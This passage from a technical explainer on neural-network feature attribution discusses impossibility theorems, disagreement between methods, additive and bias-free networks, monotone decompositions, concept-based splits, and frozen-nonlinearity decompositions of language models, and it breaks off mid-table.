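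In another test, called remove-and-retrain, researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from every picture, train a new network on the altered pictures, and measure how much accuracy drops. Pictures with missing pixels shouldn't confuse the new network, because it was trained on such pictures. But it can learn from parts of the picture that the original network ignored, and even from the positions of the missing pixels, as Srinivas and Fleuret point out. The result therefore depends on the information in the data as well as on what the original network used.

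### Staying constant within a linear region

A ReLU network is a single linear function inside each linear region, so one might expect its explanation to be the same throughout the region. Srinivas and Fleuret call this property weak dependence, and the gradient has it. They prove that, apart from a few special cases, no method that assigns one number to each input can have both weak dependence and completeness.

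Attributions that are constant across a region cannot satisfy completeness in the usual sense unless the score is also constant there. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the score minus the baseline score, and if the attributions are constant, so is their sum.

Srinivas and Fleuret use a broader definition of completeness, which requires only that some formula recover the score from the attributions and the input. The gradient would qualify if multiplying it by the input always gave the score. Their proof relies on the fact that, with D inputs, the linear function in a region has D + 1 numbers (D slopes and a constant), while an attribution map has only D. Two different linear functions must therefore share a map, and no formula can recover both from it. With one input, for example, 2x and 2x + 1 have the same slope, so the score can't be computed from the slope and the input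 alone.

The counting argument holds only if the map changes continuously with the slopes and the constant. Otherwise, one real number can encode two, for example by alternating their digits, though this would make a poor attribution. The conflict also disappears if the network has no biases or if the input and the baseline are in the same region, because the unknown constant is then zero or cancels. In other cases, Srinivas and Fleuret's full-gradient identity avoids the conflict by giving the biases their own numbers.

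They illustrate the conflict with a function of two inputs:

- x1 + 3x2 if both inputs are at most 1
- 3x1 + x2 if both inputs are greater than 1
- 0 otherwise

Take a baseline of (0, 0) and a point (c, c) with c greater than 1. On the straight line to that point, the slopes are (1, 3) until both inputs reach 1, and (3, 1) after that. Integrated gradients therefore gives x1 an attribution of 1 + 3(c − 1) and x2 an attribution of 3 + (c − 1):

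| Point | Part for x1 | Part for x2 | Slopes at the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | (3, 1) |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | (3, 1) |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | (3, 1) |

All three points are in the same region, where the score is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2. Yet x2 gets more credit at the first point, the two inputs tie at the second, and x1 gets more at the third. Srinivas and Fleuret call the first two results counterintuitive.

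No ReLU network computes this function, because it jumps. At (2, 1) it is 0, but if x2 rises slightly above 1, it is about 7. This ReLU network, however, matches it whenever both inputs are at most 1 or both are greater than 1:

x1 + 2ReLU(x1 − 1) + 3x2 − 2ReLU(x2 − 1)

Integrated gradients gives this network the same attributions as in the table, but this network is additive, so they are its exact split. At (1.5, 1.5), x1's terms are 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, and removing x1 lowers the score by 2.5 whatever the value of x2. x2 gets more credit because the score rose quickly as x2 went from 0 to 1, even though the score rises slowly with x2 at this point.

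The example is therefore weak evidence against integrated gradients. An input's share of the total is a different quantity from the effect of a small further change in that input, as with the two investments in Ancona and colleagues' example. The two quantities can rank the inputs differently even when an exact split exists. The theorem shows that one set of numbers can't measure both, so it is worth deciding in advance which is needed.

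### Predicting the effect of a small change

Many people who use attributions want to know what would happen if an input changed. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, which include integrated gradients and SHAP, can be no better than guessing at such questions. A method is linear in this sense if, when the score is a sum of terms that each depend on one input, it gives each input the attribution it would give for that input's term alone.

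They set the problem up as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether the score rises or falls as x increases near its current value. The null hypothesis is that it rises. The user sees only the attribution and then decides, perhaps with the help of a coin toss. Two numbers measure how well the user's rule works:

- **Specificity** is the probability of correctly concluding that the score rises, for the model with a rising score on which the rule does worst.
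- **Sensitivity** is the probability of correctly concluding that it falls, for the model with a falling score on which the rule does worst.

According to the theorem, a user's sensitivity and specificity never add up to more than 1 with a complete and linear method, whatever rule the user applies. A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 for both. One who always concludes that the score falls gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

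Two small ReLU networks with one input show why:

A = x

B = 3x − 4ReLU(x − 1)

A and B both output 2 at x = 2 and 0 at the baseline x = 0, so every complete method gives x an attribution of 2 in both. But between x = 1 and x = 3, A rises by 1 per unit and B falls by 1 per unit. A user who sees the same attribution for both has the same probability p of concluding that the output falls as x increases. The probability of being right is 1 − p for A and p for B, and these add up to 1.

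The general proof builds such pairs for any two behaviors. For a function of one input, completeness makes the attribution equal to the score minus the average score over the baseline values. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the desired behavior near the current input, then adjust the slope farther away until the average baseline score gives the attribution they want. With more inputs, they use a sum of one-input functions, and by linearity the other terms don't affect x's attribution.

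The proof needs two assumptions. Some of the baseline values must be outside the neighborhood the user asks about, because otherwise there is nothing to adjust. The class of models must also contain the constructed functions. ReLU networks meet this condition because a large enough one can represent any continuous piecewise-linear function exactly.

The constructed models are additive, so this result does not depend on joint terms. In both A and B, x contributes exactly 2 to the score, but this exact split does not contain the information the user wants. An attribution of zero also does not mean that an input has no effect. The function −x + 2ReLU(x − 1) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 2, so x gets zero at x = 2, although the score is rising there by 1 per unit. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility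 criteria had no effect on the measure of patient survival.

The theorem is about what users can't infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Later papers sometimes describe it inaccurately. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarize it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

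The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly shows whether a score is sensitive to an input within a small enough neighborhood. Complete methods don't benefit from a smaller neighborhood in the same way, because their attributions still depend on the score at a distant baseline. The gradient can fail for larger changes too. In B, the slope at x = 2 is −1, but lowering x to 0 lowers the score.

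### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The theorem is about the worst model in a huge class, and training may produce much better-behaved networks. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two responses to this objection.

One is a calculation for the simple scores axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is a standard normal random number and n is at least 2. They report that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time. But the proof assumes that the baseline values average 0, a condition missing from the stated result. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.9, the attribution is 0.19a − 0.1 and the slope is 2a − 1, and their signs differ less than 1% of the time. The result therefore depends on the baseline being far from the input and does not apply to complete methods in general.

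The other response is an experiment on eight datasets. Five were tables of data on wine, credit applications, chess endings, proteins and shellfish, and three were image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the network's output. From these outputs, they determined whether raising the feature raises the output on average and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They compared these correct answers with predictions from the attributions at 40 thresholds.

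SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, simpler methods sometimes did much better: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on such copies). On images, every method was close to random guessing.

The test of direction has a flaw that probably explains part of this. It predicts that raising a feature raises the output if the attribution is above a threshold, but an attribution also changes sign when the feature crosses its baseline. For the linear score 2x with a baseline of 0, the attribution is 2 at x = 1 and −2 at x = −1, although raising x raises the score in both cases. Bilodeau and colleagues centered the tabular features on zero, so with a zero baseline their prediction rule would be close to guessing even for a linear model.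 SHAP has the same problem because it compares each feature with the training data. Dividing each attribution by the feature's value minus its baseline would give the right answer for a linear model.

This also fits the finding that integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zero than with each feature's minimum, since no value is below the minimum. The flaw doesn't affect the theorem, which covers every rule, or the test of sensitivity, which ignores the sign. But the results on direction are weaker evidence about the information in the attributions than they seem.

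A user who can run the network can test it directly instead of inferring the answer from attributions. Suppose we want to know whether changing one feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by at least 0.01, and we know that the output never changes faster than the feature does. If the output changes by 0.01 somewhere in that range, it must differ from its original value over a stretch at least 0.01 long, a fifth of the range. A random point misses that stretch at most 80% of the time, so twelve runs at independent random points all miss it at most 7% of the time.

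Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and they estimate about 20,000 runs for ten features. That is practical for a watermark of ten pixels, but not for one that covers a large part of an image. They conclude that users should first state exactly what they want to know, because a direct test may then be available.

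Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could still be. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree. The paper also derives conditions under which explanations become informative, so knowing that a network is simple in some specific way can make the same attributions useful.

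### What the axioms rule out

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) find that small changes to the axioms behind integrated gradients lead to contradictions. One such change drops the baseline from completeness, so that the attributions must add up to the whole score. For a network that always outputs 3, no input affects the score, so the dummy axiom gives every input zero, and the attributions add up to 0 instead of 3.

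A method that divides up the score must therefore either credit inputs that had no effect or leave part of the score unassigned. Bach and colleagues' equal division of the bias credits such inputs, while the epsilon rule leaves some relevance with the biases.

Even with a baseline, no method can satisfy both completeness and a local version of the dummy axiom, which gives an input zero if changing it slightly has no effect. In the saturating neuron, the output at (1, 1) is flat in both inputs, so the local version gives both zero, but completeness with a baseline of (0, 0) requires their contributions to add up to 1. Gradient times input satisfies the local version, and integrated gradients satisfies completeness.

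The symmetry axiom also can't be strengthened to require equal attributions for any two inputs that play the same role in the formula, even if their values differ. For x1 + x2 at (2, 1) with a zero baseline, this would give each input 1.5, but the other axioms already give 2 to x1 and 1 to x2.

### How close the axioms come to gradient times input

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also prove that, for smooth models, completeness, the dummy axiom and linearity together keep attributions close to gradient times input, with each input measured from its baseline. The proof has three steps:

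1. Write the score as a linear function that has the same value and slopes at x, plus a remainder. This is a Taylor expansion.
2. By linearity, each attribution for the score is the attribution for the linear function plus the attribution for the remainder.
3. Completeness and the dummy axiom determine the attributions for a one-input function, since that input must get its whole change. Linearity extends this to a sum of such functions, so in the linear function each input gets its slope times its change from the baseline.

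The result is

attribution to xi = (slope in xi at x) × (xi − xi′) + (attribution to xi for the remainder)

The remainder is small if the score curves little. Let M be the largest curvature of the score anywhere, and suppose that all d inputs are between 0 and 1. The remainder is then never larger than dM/2. The theorem needs one further assumption, that changing a function by at most some amount everywhere changes its attributions by at most L times that amount. The attributions for the remainder, taken together as a vector, then have a length of at most

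L × d × M / 2

For a linear model M is zero, and all methods that satisfy the axioms agree exactly.

The extra assumption holds for Shapley values, which are averages of differences between scores. It fails for integrated gradients, because a function can be tiny everywhere and still have steep slopes. For example, 0.01 × sin(1000(x1 − x2)) never exceeds 0.01 in size. But at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), its slopes along the line between these points are 10 and −10, so integrated gradients gives the inputs 10 and −10. A similar bound still holds for integrated gradients, because the slopes at any point on the line differ from those at x by at most M times the distance between the two points.

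The bound is loose when there are many inputs. For Shapley values with d inputs, L is at most 2√d, so the bound is d^1.5 times the curvature M. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, which makes the bound about 22,000 times the curvature, so it guarantees very little unless the network is almost linear.

A more basic problem is that the theorem's bound becomes infinite for ReLU networks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose to extend the theorem to these networks by smoothing them slightly and then letting the smoothing shrink to nothing, but a kink curves more sharply as the smoothing shrinks, so M grows without limit. The saturating neuron shows that no finite bound based on curvature away from the kink could work. It is linear on both sides of the kink, yet at (1, 1) gradient times input gives 0 and 0, while every complete method must give a total of 1. The theorem therefore explains well why methods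 agree on nearly linear models, such as the small film-review network, but it doesn't show that they agree on ReLU networks in general.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond to these difficulties by keeping only linearity and building attributions from simple pieces. In one of their examples, each input's attribution is the average output when that input keeps its value and the others vary uniformly between 0 and 1. At (1, 1), this gives 1/2 to each input of the threshold neuron and 1 to each input of the saturating neuron. The saturating neuron's attributions add up to 2, twice its output, so the method does not satisfy completeness.

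### How often methods disagree

Different methods can report different numbers and still lead a user to the same conclusion. In the two-layer example ReLU(x3 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)) at (2, 1, 3), the attributions to x1 and x2 differ across gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values. But all three methods rank x3 first, x1 second and x2 third by size, and they agree on the sign of each attribution. The conclusions do differ for the minimum of two inputs at (3, 1), where integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x2 and Shapley values attribute half to each input.

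Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement. Of these, 24 said that the numbers from different methods aren't directly comparable. They cared more about the following:

| What differs between two explanations | Data scientists who call it a disagreement |
|---|---|
| Which features are at the top | 21 of 25 |
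| Whether a top feature counts for or against the prediction | 19 of 25 |
| The order of the top features | 18 of 25 |
| The relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score | 16 of 25 |

In their ordinary work, 22 of the 25 people nearly always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree by these standards. One described a loan denial in which a past bankruptcy counted toward the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

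Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. They applied the measures to six attribution methods, four datasets and eight models, including neural networks, and found that the methods often disagreed on every type of model and data. Sarpong and Commey reported a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 means identical rankings.

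Data scientists seem to have no good way to settle these conflicts. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know what to do.

Joint terms cause only part of the disagreement between explanations. *GRANITE* (2026) separates that part from disagreement about how to fill in absent features. In its example, the feature x4 enters the model only through the term 2x4, so it has no interactions. Independent sampling recovers that term, but conditional sampling adds a nonlinear part because x4 is correlated with another feature that the model uses. The paper's method searches for regions of the data where explanations agree, so that users can at least tell where the choice of method matters.

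Benchmarks have the same problem, so they can't settle which method is best. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares measures of how faithfully an explanation reflects a model, and finds that they conflict on tabular data. We would expect this from the theorems above. A test based on removing single inputs favors different attributions from a test based on removing large groups, and a test based on small changes to the inputs favors the gradient.

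Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds conflicting attributions among models of different types that make equivalent predictions. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and free of ties all at once. This is because retrained models swap one correlated feature for another, which can happen even if every model is additive.

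## Networks built so that an exact split exists

One can change the network instead of dividing up a score that has no exact split. The designs below differ in how closely they meet three conditions: the parts add up to the score, each part depends on only one input, and the parts predict the effect of removing any of the inputs.

### Additive networks

The most direct design gives each input its own small network and adds up the outputs:

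score = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

Each f can have any number of kinks, but it takes only one input, so the score is additive by construction. Once the user picks a baseline, each input's part is the change in its own f from that baseline, and these parts meet all three demands. The user can also plot each f over its whole range to see whether raising an input would raise the score, which a single attribution can't show even for an additive model.

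These networks can't represent interactions between inputs. On 0/1 inputs the threshold neuron computes AND, and the closest additive score is −1/4 + x1/2 + x2/2, which is off by 1/4 at all four points. A cutoff of 1/2 on this score still classifies every point correctly. No additive score and cutoff can do the same for the example from Dejl and colleagues, where the task is to tell whether two binary inputs are equal. The scores at (0, 0) and (1, 1) would both have to be above the cutoff and those at (0, 1) and (1, 0) both below it, but in an additive score the two pairs of scores have the same sum.

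Refaeli and colleagues study a more flexible version, which also has subnetworks for chosen groups of inputs. They call the size of the largest group the order of the network. Their test accuracies suggest what pairs are worth on tables of data:

| Dataset | Single inputs only | Some pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 86.2% | 87.8% | 88.9% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.4% |
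| Heart Disease | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.2% |

The tie on heart disease is weak evidence, because the test set has only 61 patients. On a bike-sharing dataset, networks with selected groups of up to two, three and four inputs reached 91.63%, 91.80% and 92.95%. These comparisons are all between additive networks, so they don't show how much accuracy an unrestricted network would add. The design also suits tables better than images, because eight features form only 28 pairs, while a 224-by-224-pixel photograph has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels.

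If a subnetwork takes a group of inputs, the split is exact only if groups can have their own terms, and the terms the network computes are not the only possible ones. For example, a subnetwork for x1 and x2 could contain the whole threshold neuron. Its term at (2, 1) would be 2, although x1 alone produces 1 of that. Computing the joint terms separates what x1 produces alone from what requires both inputs, and for a pair this takes only four runs of the subnetwork.

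### Guarantees for additive networks

An exact split also makes other questions easier to answer, and Refaeli and colleagues used it to find sufficient explanations. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the predicted class the same, however the other inputs vary within a given range. The full set of inputs is always sufficient, so the aim is to find the smallest sufficient set.

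If each subnetwork has one input, it is easy to find the smallest sufficient set, which is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the class when held fixed. Suppose the class depends on whether the score is positive, and the score is currently 5. A verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output, finds how far each input's term can fall as that input varies over its allowed range. These worst-case drops add up, so a group of inputs can vary without changing the class if its drops total less than 5. We let the inputs with the smallest drops vary first and stop before the total reaches 5. The inputs that remain fixed are the smallest sufficient set.

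This procedure fails when inputs interact. In the saturating neuron at (1, 1), letting either input alone vary between 0 and 1 leaves the output unchanged, but letting both vary can change it by 1. Refaeli and colleagues proved that, with interactions, the problem is as hard in the worst case as it is for unrestricted networks, even if the size of each interacting group is capped at a fixed number of inputs. Solving it may take exponentially many calls to the verifier.

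The proof starts with a logical formula that is true if at least one of several AND conditions holds. Each condition has a subnetwork that outputs 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score is the sum of these outputs minus 1/2, so it is positive exactly when the formula is true. Finding the smallest sufficient set therefore means finding the fewest variables whose values guarantee that the formula is true, a problem known to be this hard.

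One of two ways around the problem is to choose groups of inputs that fall into small blocks, where no two blocks share an input. Worst-case drops add up across blocks, so the method for single inputs gives an exact answer when applied to blocks instead. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest block.

The other way allows overlapping groups but requires more than sufficiency. An input shared by several subnetworks is set to its worst value in each one separately. In the paper's example, x2 feeds two subnetworks. With x2 = 0 they output −2 and 3, and with x2 = 1 they output 3 and −2, so the score is 1 either way and x2 can safely vary. But if x2 is set separately for each subnetwork, the total can fall to −4, so the method keeps x2 fixed. Its guarantees are valid, but its sets can be larger than necessary.

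On nine datasets, Refaeli and colleagues compared both methods with two simpler ones that release one input at a time. With separate blocks, Refaeli and colleagues' sets were the smallest on average on every dataset. For German credit data, their sets contained 31% of the features, compared with 66% and 55% for the simpler methods. They took 216 seconds to find, compared with 3,064 and 1,620. With overlapping groups, their sets were the smallest on only four of the nine datasets.

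The guarantees cover changes of only up to a tenth of a standard deviation in continuous features. When the researchers let features vary over their full range in the heart disease data, the average set produced by the method for overlapping groups grew from 29% to 61% of the features.

### Networks without biases

Removing the biases is a much smaller change to a network. Without them, no ReLU gate changes state along the line from a zero baseline to the input, so integrated gradients gives the same result as gradient times input.

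*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* uses this result to replace about 128 gradient computations with one. The saving matters most to researchers who compute attributions at every training step, for example to penalize a network for relying on unwanted inputs. The paper also extends the result to networks in which multiplying the inputs by t multiplies the score by tᵏ for some fixed k. For these networks, integrated gradients equals gradient times input, divided by k. For x1 × x2, k is 2, so each input gets half the product.

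To measure the cost, the paper trains three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. Top-5 accuracy counts a picture as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring ones:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without biases | Difference between the two methods with biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
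| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The last two columns give the average relative difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients. Without biases, the remaining difference comes from approximating the integral. Removing the biases reduces accuracy slightly, though the ResNet-50 variant makes about a fifth more errors.

The loss of expressive power could matter more on other data. A network without biases always outputs zero for an input of zeros, and doubling every input doubles every class's score, so the predicted class stays the same. For photographs this can be an advantage. Lowering the contrast greatly reduced the accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet but didn't affect that of the version without biases. But if the only input is a positive measurement, such as blood pressure, the network predicts the same class at every value, so it can't learn a cutoff.

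The paper also finds that removing biases made almost no difference in predicting ten-year survival from a medical survey. This is weaker evidence than it seems that networks can do without biases, because the survey data were one-hot encoded. Each attribute has one 0/1 input per category, and exactly one of them is 1, so the inputs for an attribute add up to 1 and the network can use that sum as a bias.

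The attributions in these networks add up to the score, but the gates still depend on all the inputs. An input's attribution can therefore change when other inputs change, and it does not always predict the effect of removing that input, as with the bias-free neuron ReLU(x1 − x2).

### A difference of two monotone networks

Additive networks and networks without biases both require training a new network. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) instead rewrites an existing ReLU network, without changing its output, as the difference of two monotone and convex networks. Monotone means that a network's output never falls when an input rises, and convex means that its graph only bends upward.

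For a neuron with one negative weight, the rewriting is

ReLU(x1 − x2) = max(x1, x2) − x2

At (2, 1) this is 2 − 1 = 1. At (1, 3) the gate is off, so the neuron outputs 0, which the new form computes as 3 − 3.

In a deeper network, each neuron passes on two numbers whose difference is its original output. A positive weight adds each number to the same side of the next neuron, and a negative weight swaps the sides. No weight in the new network is negative, and the only subtraction comes at the end. For non-negative inputs, the two-layer example ReLU(x3 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)) becomes

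max(x3 + 1, x1 + x2) − max(x1 + x2, 1)

At (2, 1, 3) this is 4 − 3 = 1, as before.

The saturating neuron shows why this might help with attribution. It becomes

(1 + x1 + x2) − max(x1 + x2, 1)

At (1, 1), both halves have a slope of 1 in each input. These slopes cancel in the original neuron, so gradient times input gives zero for both inputs, but applying it to either half alone gives a nonzero contribution for each. Treating the halves separately can also be misleading. In ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), the positive half is x1 + x2 for non-negative inputs, so x1 receives a contribution even though it has no effect on the output.

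Nothing cancels until the end, so the numbers grow very large in deep networks. Zimmermann and Loho rescale them in the forward pass and subtract part of the gradient in the backward pass. A parameter α sets how much they subtract. At α = 0 they keep the gradients of the two halves, and at α = 0.5 they recover the original network's gradient, except for its scale.

They tested the resulting heatmaps on 566 photographs with outlined objects. One test checks whether the highest-ranked pixel lies inside the object. On VGG-16, their SplitCAM method, which multiplies these adjusted gradients by the activations of an intermediate layer, passed for 93.8% of the photographs. Guided backpropagation, the best of the older methods, passed for 88.7%, and integrated gradients for 79.7%. On ResNet18, SplitCAM led the best older method by only 0.1 percentage points, 97.2% to 97.1%.

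Finding the object does not show what the network used, so another test replaces pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the class's score drops. The SplitCAM setting that scored 93.8% got 1.590 on this test, compared with 1.585 for a random ranking and 2.474 for the best older method. Random rankings may do well because scattered changes disrupt the picture, but the older method still scored well above the random ranking. A different SplitCAM setting scored 2.404 on this test and 83.6% on the object test.

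It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the decomposition. For SplitGrad, which uses the adjusted gradients alone, the highest-ranked pixel was inside the object for 89.8% of pictures at α = 0.5, 95.6% at 0.35 and 40.1% at 0. Without the adjustment, the gradients of the two halves did much worse than the original gradient, and a mixture gave the best results. The 93.8% setting also uses a shortcut for max-pooling layers that does not preserve monotonicity or convexity.

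The rewriting doesn't reduce accuracy, since the output is unchanged. Zimmermann and Loho contrast this with networks that are monotone by design, which can represent fewer functions. For example, a single monotone network can't compute x1 − x2.

But the exact split divides the score into two halves, not into a contribution from each input. On 0/1 inputs, max(x1, x2) gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the four-point test, so the interaction in ReLU(x1 − x2) is still present in the positive half. The halves also aren't unique, since adding 5x1 to both leaves the output the same but makes x1 look more important in each. Dividing a half among the inputs therefore still requires an attribution method, with the same choices as before.

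### Concepts with an affine path to the score

The last design splits the score among concepts instead of raw inputs. A concept is a property such as a texture or an object part, and a number measures how strongly it is present. In an image classifier, the final layer typically computes each class's score as an affine function of the features below it, which means a weighted sum plus a constant. If the features can in turn be written as an affine function of concept strengths, so can the score:

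score = b + a1 × (strength of concept 1) + a2 × (strength of concept 2) + …

Each concept's contribution is its weight times its strength, and this split among concepts meets all three requirements. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding a concept to a baseline of zeros, removing it from the full set, and multiplying its strength by the gradient all give this same number.

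They tested this on ResNet-50. For each run they took 25,000 ImageNet photographs, used half to find 5, 25 or 50 concepts, and measured errors on the rest. An encoder turns the network's features into concept strengths, and a decoder turns the strengths back into features. The additivity error is the typical gap between the sum of the parts, including the constant, and the score computed from the decoded features.

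With four kinds of affine decoder, including sparse autoencoders, this error was below 0.00002, which is rounding error. With a decoder that contained a ReLU layer, it was 0.78 to 3.49 for adding concepts one at a time and 0.87 to 4.46 for removing them, and it grew with the number of concepts. Gradient times input had an error of at most 0.25, probably because this method would be exact for a ReLU decoder without biases.

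When the additivity error is zero, the parts add up to the score computed from the decoded features. This score can differ from the original network's because a few dozen concepts can't reproduce 2,048 features perfectly. Kůr and colleagues call the gap between the two scores the fidelity error. They prove that it is at most the error in the decoded features times the largest factor by which the final layer can magnify an error. In their tests, the gap was about a quarter of this limit just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one step earlier. Training a new final stage on the concept strengths reduced the gap by at most about 9%, so most of it probably comes from information that the concepts leave out.

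A concept bottleneck model avoids this gap because it is trained to compute its prediction from the concepts. Its split is exact if its last step is affine. For a network that is already trained, the split comes with a fidelity error, and it applies to the score before the softmax because the softmax is not affine.

In either case, the step from pixels to concepts is as nonlinear as before. Suppose a network's only concept is c = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and its score is 1 + 3c. At (2, 1), c is 2 and contributes exactly 6 to the score. But c is the threshold neuron, so x1 alone accounts for 3 of that 6, x2 alone accounts for none, and the remaining 3 is a joint term of both inputs.

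## Language models with their nonlinear parts held fixed

A large language model's output cannot be split exactly among the tokens of its prompt. But if we hold the model's nonlinear parts fixed at the values they take on one prompt, as with the gates of a ReLU network, the output becomes an exact sum. Researchers have used this to write the output as a sum with one term per token, and to draw graphs of the steps between the prompt and the output.

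### The nonlinear parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and keeps a running list of the same length, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Each layer adds to this list twice. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. The model uses the residual stream at the last position to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

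Most of these steps multiply by fixed weights and add up the results. The nonlinear parts are mostly products of two factors, like ReLU(z) = gate × z:

- **Normalization** divides the residual stream by its overall size.
- **Attention** takes a weighted average of vectors called values, one from each position. The values are linear in the normalized residual stream, but the attention weights are not. They depend on how well a query vector from the current position matches a key vector from each position it can look back to.
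- **A gated activation**, common in recent MLPs, computes two pre-activations, g and u, from the same input and outputs Swish(g) × u.

Freezing means treating the divisor, the attention weights and all or part of Swish(g) as constants. For example, suppose a position attends to two tokens with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are 10 and 2. With the weights frozen, the tokens contribute 8 and 0.4, which add up exactly to the output of 8.4. If we delete the first token, the frozen weights give an output of 0.4. But attention weights always add up to 1, so the second token's weight rises to 1 and the real output is 2.

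Normalization has a similar effect. If the residual stream contains only the numbers 3 and 4, their root mean square is about 3.54, and dividing by it turns the 3 into 0.85. If the 4 drops to 0, the divisor falls to 2.12 and the 3 becomes 1.41. With a frozen divisor, the 3 would still become 0.85.

### One matrix for each token

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze all of these factors in whole models. The method leaves the model's output unchanged and alters only the calculation of the gradient, which treats the frozen factors as constants. Since the output is a vector, the gradient becomes a table of slopes called a Jacobian, and Golden calls the frozen version the detached Jacobian. It contains one matrix J for each token's embedding x:

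output = J0 x0 + J1 x1 + … + Jk xk

In Llama 3.2 3B, an embedding has 3,072 numbers, so each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072. Many open models have no biases in their linear layers, so no constant term is left over. The logit of any candidate next token is a weighted sum of the numbers in the output vector, so it also splits into one number per prompt token.

Golden tested the formula on six families of models, up to a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the typical error was about a millionth of the output's spread in 32-bit arithmetic and a thousandth in 16-bit arithmetic. Rounding would produce errors of about this size. The ordinary Jacobian didn't reproduce the output.

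Golden then decomposed each matrix into pairs of directions, one in the input and one in the output, ranked by strength. A few pairs accounted for most of each matrix. For Llama 3.2 3B, the strongest output directions corresponded to words such as "one" and "most", which was the model's top prediction. Some input directions corresponded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", but others had no clear connection to it.

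The tiny error confirms that the software froze the right factors, but it is weak evidence that the terms are meaningful. For any output vector y and any nonzero embedding x0, the matrix y x0ᵀ / (x0 · x0) maps x0 to y. If we gave the first token this matrix and every other token a zero matrix, the sum would be just as exact. Golden's matrices deserve more attention than these because they come from the model's own weights.

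The sum meets the first of the three demands on a split, that the parts add up to the score. It doesn't meet the demand that each part depend only on its own input, because every matrix depends on the whole prompt. Golden shows this with a model that generates a text starting "The 201". The first token's embedding stays the same as the text grows, but its matrix changes with each new token.

The formula also holds only at the exact prompt where Golden computed it, so "locally linear" in the paper's title refers to a single point. A frozen ReLU network matches the original throughout a linear region, but the factors frozen in a transformer normally vary smoothly, changing as soon as the input does. For example, Swish(1) is 0.731, and freezing its gate there gives a slope of 0.731. When the input rises to 1.1, the frozen version rises by 0.073, but Swish rises by 0.094.

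Measuring the effect of small changes requires the ordinary Jacobian. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find how far a small change in each token's embedding could move a chosen property of the prediction, such as one token's logit. These influences are never negative and don't add up to the logit. Two of the paper's measures, which concern the whole predicted distribution, beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset on two benchmarks that remove tokens from the input.

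### Several exact sums for one product

Even among sums that come from the model's own weights, there is more than one exact choice. A gated activation multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If the two factors are 3 and 4, the product is 12, and the attributions depend on how we treat the multiplication:

| Treatment | Part for the 3 | Part for the 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the first factor | 0 | 12 | 12 |
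| Freeze the second factor | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Half rule | 6 | 6 | 12 |
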